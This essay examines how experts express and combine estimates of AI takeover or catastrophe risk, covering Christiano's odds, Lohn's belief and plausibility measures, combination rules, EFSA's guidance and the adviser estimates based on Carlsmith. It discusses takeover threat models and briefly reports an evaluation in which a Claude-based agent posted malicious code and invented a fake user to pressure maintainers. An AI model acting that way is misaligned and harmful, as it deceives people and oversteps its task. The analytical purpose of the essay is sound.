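In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent a way of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) both reported the lecture without giving a probability, so their readers could not tell what "high" meant. A 2% chance of losing control of the world is high by the standards of aviation, but some readers would take "high" to mean more likely than not.

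Christiano had given a figure. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano found it hard to say what counts as a high risk, but called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him how high he would put the risk over the next 6 to 12 months, much as a State Department official had once asked Kent what odds his board had in mind. His answers in the lecture and in Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), depend on the period and on what people do.

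| Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Next year | Developers race ahead without precautions | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Next three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Next three years | Governments slow development | Lower, but still "exceptionally high" |

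The estimates are consistent with one another. If the annual risk were constant, an even chance over three years would be about 21% per year, which fits the second row. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept the condition in its headline. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) used the first row, but Christiano had been less precise. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so "more like 10%" could mean 5% or 20%. Constantin's headline also identified Christiano as a board member, although the article makes clear that he was speaking as a private citizen.

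Headlines also changed his verbal claims. According to Wells's subheading, AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given even odds of a takeover under one assumption, and then said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Gibbs's headline changed this to the most likely reason "you" will die. The most likely cause of death can still be unlikely. Someone with a 25% chance of dying from AI, a 20% chance of dying from heart disease and smaller chances of everything else would fit his description, but would have a 75% chance of dying from something else.

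Leaving out the number made the warning harder to question, because a sceptic who thinks the risk is 5% knows they disagree with an estimate of 50% but cannot tell whether they disagree with "high".

In other respects Christiano's claims were easier to question than Hubinger's, because he explained much more. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, deciding what happens on Earth, and being as hard for anyone to stop as the US military would be for one person. As evidence that AI systems already deceive people to reach a goal, he described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a software-sharing site. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it invented another user to pressure them.

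He also proposed that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because a company that slowed down for safety could otherwise lose its methods to a rival that did not. He thought better security would take at least several months and admitted that few people share his view. Critics don't need to agree on whether the risk of a takeover is 1%, 10% or 50% to dispute whether the drawbacks of a pause would be too great, or whether intruders with little skill really got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, as he said they had.

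## A proposal to report ignorance separately from probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers ask not only how likely an AI catastrophe is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. An expert who says 25% may have good evidence on both sides or almost none on either, and policymakers cannot tell which from the number alone.

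### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

| Question about the next roll | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much evidence supports a star? (belief) | 1 face certainly has one | 1/6, or 17% |
| How far could a star be possible? (plausibility) | 4 faces might have one | 4/6, or 67% |
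| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1 of the 3 visible faces has one | 1/3, or 33% |

Belief and plausibility differ because three faces of the die are hidden. If the observer saw them all, the three answers would be the same.

Belief and plausibility come from a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, formally defines the belief in a claim as the total weight of evidence that implies it, and its plausibility as one minus the belief in its opposite. Unlike probabilities, the beliefs in a claim and in its opposite need not add up to one. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, a jury has 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence.

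Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability by leaving ignorance out:

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Very different experts can therefore give the same probability.

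| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The poorly informed expert is like someone who has seen four faces of a thousand-sided die, found a star on one, and estimated that 25% of the faces have stars. If the next four faces all had stars, the estimate would jump to 63%. The well-informed expert has seen every face, so further inspection wouldn't change the estimate. A minister deciding whether to pay for more research needs to know which kind of expert gave the estimate. A distribution over probabilities, like the one Bates simulated, can also show this difference, but Lohn objects that analysts would have to assume a shape for it that the evidence rarely justifies.

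Lohn applies the idea to the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project, whose estimates he gives as 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it. But nobody asked either group for three numbers, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs differed.

Lohn uses "ignorance" more narrowly than Stirling does in his matrix. He means missing evidence about an event that someone has already named, which is closer to strict uncertainty. This is hard to measure outside simple cases such as a die, whose hidden faces anyone can count. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the necessary information they have, but they can answer only if they know how much is necessary. He concedes that his measures, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable",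 and says that their main purpose is clearer communication, not accuracy.

The conversion to a probability also depends on a convention. Lohn's formula assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead assumed that half of the hidden faces had stars would put the chance of a star at 42% and the poorly informed expert's probability at about 50% instead of 25%.

### Combining two experts

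Suppose expert A assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while expert B assigns 20% and 80%. Neither reports any ignorance, so their triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). The analyst multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 (agree) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agree) |

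The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales what is left, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert gave. That is reasonable if each has separate evidence against catastrophe, since two independent reasons for doubt are stronger than one. If both have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. When neither expert reports any ignorance and both are weighted equally, it equals the geometric mean of odds and gives 17.4%.

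The experts may also have meant that they had no evidence against catastrophe and were ignorant about the rest, in which case their triplets would be (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.20, 0, 0.80).

| What the experts meant | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain about the rest, separate evidence | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certain about the rest, separate evidence | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
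| Certain about the rest, same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Ignorant about the rest, separate evidence | Either rule | 32% | 100% |

The same two percentages produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the method, so the analyst who chooses the method has a great deal of influence. This is a good reason to ask Lohn's extra questions, because the answers would rule out some of the rows. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so pooling usually suits their estimates better than the two rules that assume independent evidence.

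### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In his example, which *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for these calculations, works through, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so after rescaling:

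0.0001 ÷ 0.0001 = 1

Dempster's rule assigns certainty to the patient having a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. The same could happen with estimates of AI risk. If one adviser were 99% sure of extinction, another were 99% sure that all would be well, and both gave permanent tyranny the remaining 1%, the rule would assign certainty to tyranny.

Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% of the weight to ignorance, which is sensible but gives the patient almost no information. The absurd answer arises because the calculation treats both doctors as fully reliable when they cannot both be right. If the analyst instead treats each doctor as 90% reliable and moves the remaining 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 1% for the tumour and 47% for each of the other diseases. The guide also gets a realistic result from Dempster's rule by reformulating the problem.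 Lohn accepts that the rules can produce paradoxes and that none is always best.

### The event and the decision

The triplet also requires people to agree on what counts as the event. If one of the die's visible "blank" faces has a scratch that some people would call a star, the belief in a star is 1/6 or 2/6 depending on whether the scratch counts, and looking at the hidden faces will not settle that. This is ambiguity in Stirling's sense, and Lohn sets it aside early in the brief.

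The way an event is defined can greatly change its probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) contrasts the chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one conversation does so during a year. If the chance per conversation is one in ten million and the system has ten million conversations a year, the chance per year is 63%.

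Even when people agree on the event, a minister who receives an interval has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the interval is the 3% to 32% from Yager's rule, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard costing 5 units would prevent it.

| Rule | Chance used | Expected loss without the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: use belief | 3% | 3 | Do not buy |
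| Use Lohn's probability | 4.2% | 4.2 | Do not buy |
| Use the midpoint | 17.5% | 17.5 | Buy |
| Cautious: use plausibility | 32% | 32 | Buy |

A minister can also choose a weight *w* for the upper end, although the weight cannot be determined from the evidence. The expected loss is then 3 + 29*w*, and the safeguard is worth buying if *w* is more than about 7%, so even a mostly optimistic minister might buy it.

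The cautious rule becomes extreme when experts know little. It would justify spending almost the entire value of what is at stake, given the poorly informed expert's plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn expects that such large figures may encourage more aggressive policies. But the rule can also count against those policies. For example, a long ban on AI might leave people without a defence against some future pandemic, and that outcome also has a high plausibility if there is little evidence against it.

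Gasiola and colleagues describe the same choice in European law. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. When the probability is uncertain, an assessor can use the upper bound to be cautious or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary regulation. Choosing between them requires a value judgment about which mistake is worse, and Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of method political.

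The Act leaves part of this choice to the companies it regulates. A company whose system falls into a listed high-risk area can exempt the system by judging that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. For example, a company could collect very little data, find no record of harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which is close to Stirling's proposal. They also think the Act implies that assessors should consider severity before probability, since it bans some practices however likely the harm is.

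### Numbers with a list of omissions

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, uses ordinary probabilities but reports what they leave out. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) explain in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that EFSA's scientists should combine as many sources of uncertainty as they can into one quantitative statement, and must describe the rest in words beside it. The number is then conditional on assumptions about everything they could not quantify, and they must say that they do not know how likely other conditions are.

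An assessment of a food additive might, for example, report a 95% chance that fewer than one person in a thousand eats more than the safe amount, assuming the additive does not affect unborn children, which nobody has tested. A reader can then see both the probability and the gap in knowledge that could make it irrelevant.

Benford and colleagues prefer numbers to words partly for Kent's reason, that people understand the same words differently. They add that words often contain hidden value judgements. A scientist who calls a risk "negligible" has judged it small enough to ignore, but EFSA leaves that decision to officials and asks its scientists only to describe the uncertainty. To keep these jobs separate, everyone must first agree on a well-defined question, so they must settle much of the ambiguity before the assessment begins.

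Every EFSA panel and unit tried the draft guidance on at least one assessment over a year, which shows that a large scientific body can work this way. The approach avoids Lohn's problem of putting a number on missing evidence. Its weakness is that readers may remember the number and forget the list, as happened with the footnote about early deaths in the *Reactor Safety Study*. For AI catastrophe, the list might also matter much more than the number.

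EFSA's scientists do not try to include unknown unknowns, whereas Ord gave unforeseen human-caused risks a one in 30 chance. Neither approach shows how anyone could discover such risks.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list of known dangers. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, which moves events from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process as they learn more.

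Their model for this is terrorism insurance in the United States. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The request specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which of their customers were in the path of the dust, although no such attack had ever happened. But the programme did not ask for the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the underwriters' job.

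A made-up example shows what the method could add. Suppose AI accidents have so far cost $1 billion a year. The writers describe a failure of the electricity grid that would cost $1 trillion, and the underwriters give it a one in 200 chance each year:

$1 billion + (1/200 × $1 trillion) = $6 billion a year

An analyst who used only the historical record would have missed five-sixths of the expected loss. If the underwriters had instead put the chance at one in 20,000, the story would have added only $50 million.

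Carpenter and colleagues' analysis supports keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. People who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its chances, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests. But requiring details can lower an estimate if the writers find they cannot explain how one step leads to the next.

The method cannot show how many disasters remain unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it does not solve this problem. Underwriters are good at pricing events that resemble past claims, but they have no special knowledge of extinction, and no insurer would survive it to pay claims. The method is therefore more useful for large disasters that people would survive.

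### Experts who disagree in words

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an official international assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), gives no probability that people will lose control of AI. It reports that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be.

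They do explain what the experts disagree about. AI systems would need the ability to escape human control, a tendency to use it, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. A minister learns more from this than readers of the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia learned from "serious possibility". But "some" and "others" do not show how many experts are on each side or what odds they have in mind.

The vague wording may have helped people with opposing views work on the same document. Hinton, who called Hubinger's 10% "not unreasonable", and Narayanan, who thinks such estimates should not guide policy, were both senior advisers to the report. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor was one of the writers.

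Bengio and colleagues do use numbers for questions that people can check sooner. In a pilot study they report, the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. For AI's abilities in 2030, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from a halt in progress to systems that match people at mental work. They call all four plausible but do not say which is most likely. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which made the scenario of a halt much less likely than it had seemed. Readers cannot tell from the word "plausible" how much the probabilities have shifted.

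### Rewriting Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's first estimate, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, is a good candidate for plural and conditional advice because several reviewers answered the same questions. The first step is to define the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which could happen even if people survived and prospered. Carlsmith's first five premises describe disempowerment, and the sixth adds a judgement about how bad it would be. A minister could receive this advice instead of "5%":

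> This advice is about one possible outcome, in which AI systems with goals their developers did not intend permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Some or all people might survive. Informed people disagree, for different reasons, about how likely this outcome is.

| Adviser | Chance by 2070 | Chance if capable agents are possible and there are strong incentives to build them | Main reason |
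|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% | Safe agents will not be much harder to build |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.7% | People will stop the damage from spreading |
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 10% | Each step is uncertain |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% | Such agents are unlikely by 2070, but would be hard to stop |
| Lifland | 32% | 54% | Safe agents are hard to build, and failures are hard to contain |

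> You will have to judge how bad this outcome would be. Carlsmith thinks it would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, but the superforecasters put the chance of that at 40%. These figures, which date from 2021 to 2023, leave out the deliberate misuse of AI, dangerous systems that escape before deployment, and routes to disaster that nobody has described. None of the advisers estimated how much a particular law would change the risk.

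Each row is the product of one adviser's answers, except the superforecasters' row, which is the product of the group's medians. The figures may be somewhat low, as Soares warned about estimates with many steps.

The minister can now see how new evidence would change the estimates. As companies build more capable agents, the third column becomes more relevant than the second, and Wallace's figure rises from 1.7% to 21% while the superforecasters' barely changes. The superforecasters' largest remaining disagreement with Lifland is about whether people could contain an AI system already doing serious damage. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance of failure, and Lifland gave 80%. Research money would be better spent on exercises in which officials try to shut down a misbehaving system than on another survey about the total risk.

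The minister can also find policies that most of the advisers would support. Suppose again that the outcome would be a loss of 100 units. A measure that would prevent it and costs 0.5 units is worth taking on every figure in the third column except Thorstad's. If the measure costs 5 units, it is worth taking on Carlsmith's, Wallace's and Lifland's figures, but not on the superforecasters'. In the second case, the minister only needs to decide whether the risk is above 5%.

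But the minister no longer has a single figure to give to journalists, put into a cost-benefit calculation or use as political cover. Companies and campaigners can each quote the row that suits them. The official who drew up the table has also already influenced the choice by deciding what to include, since leaving out Thorstad would raise the lowest figure in the third column from 0.00015% to 0.7%.
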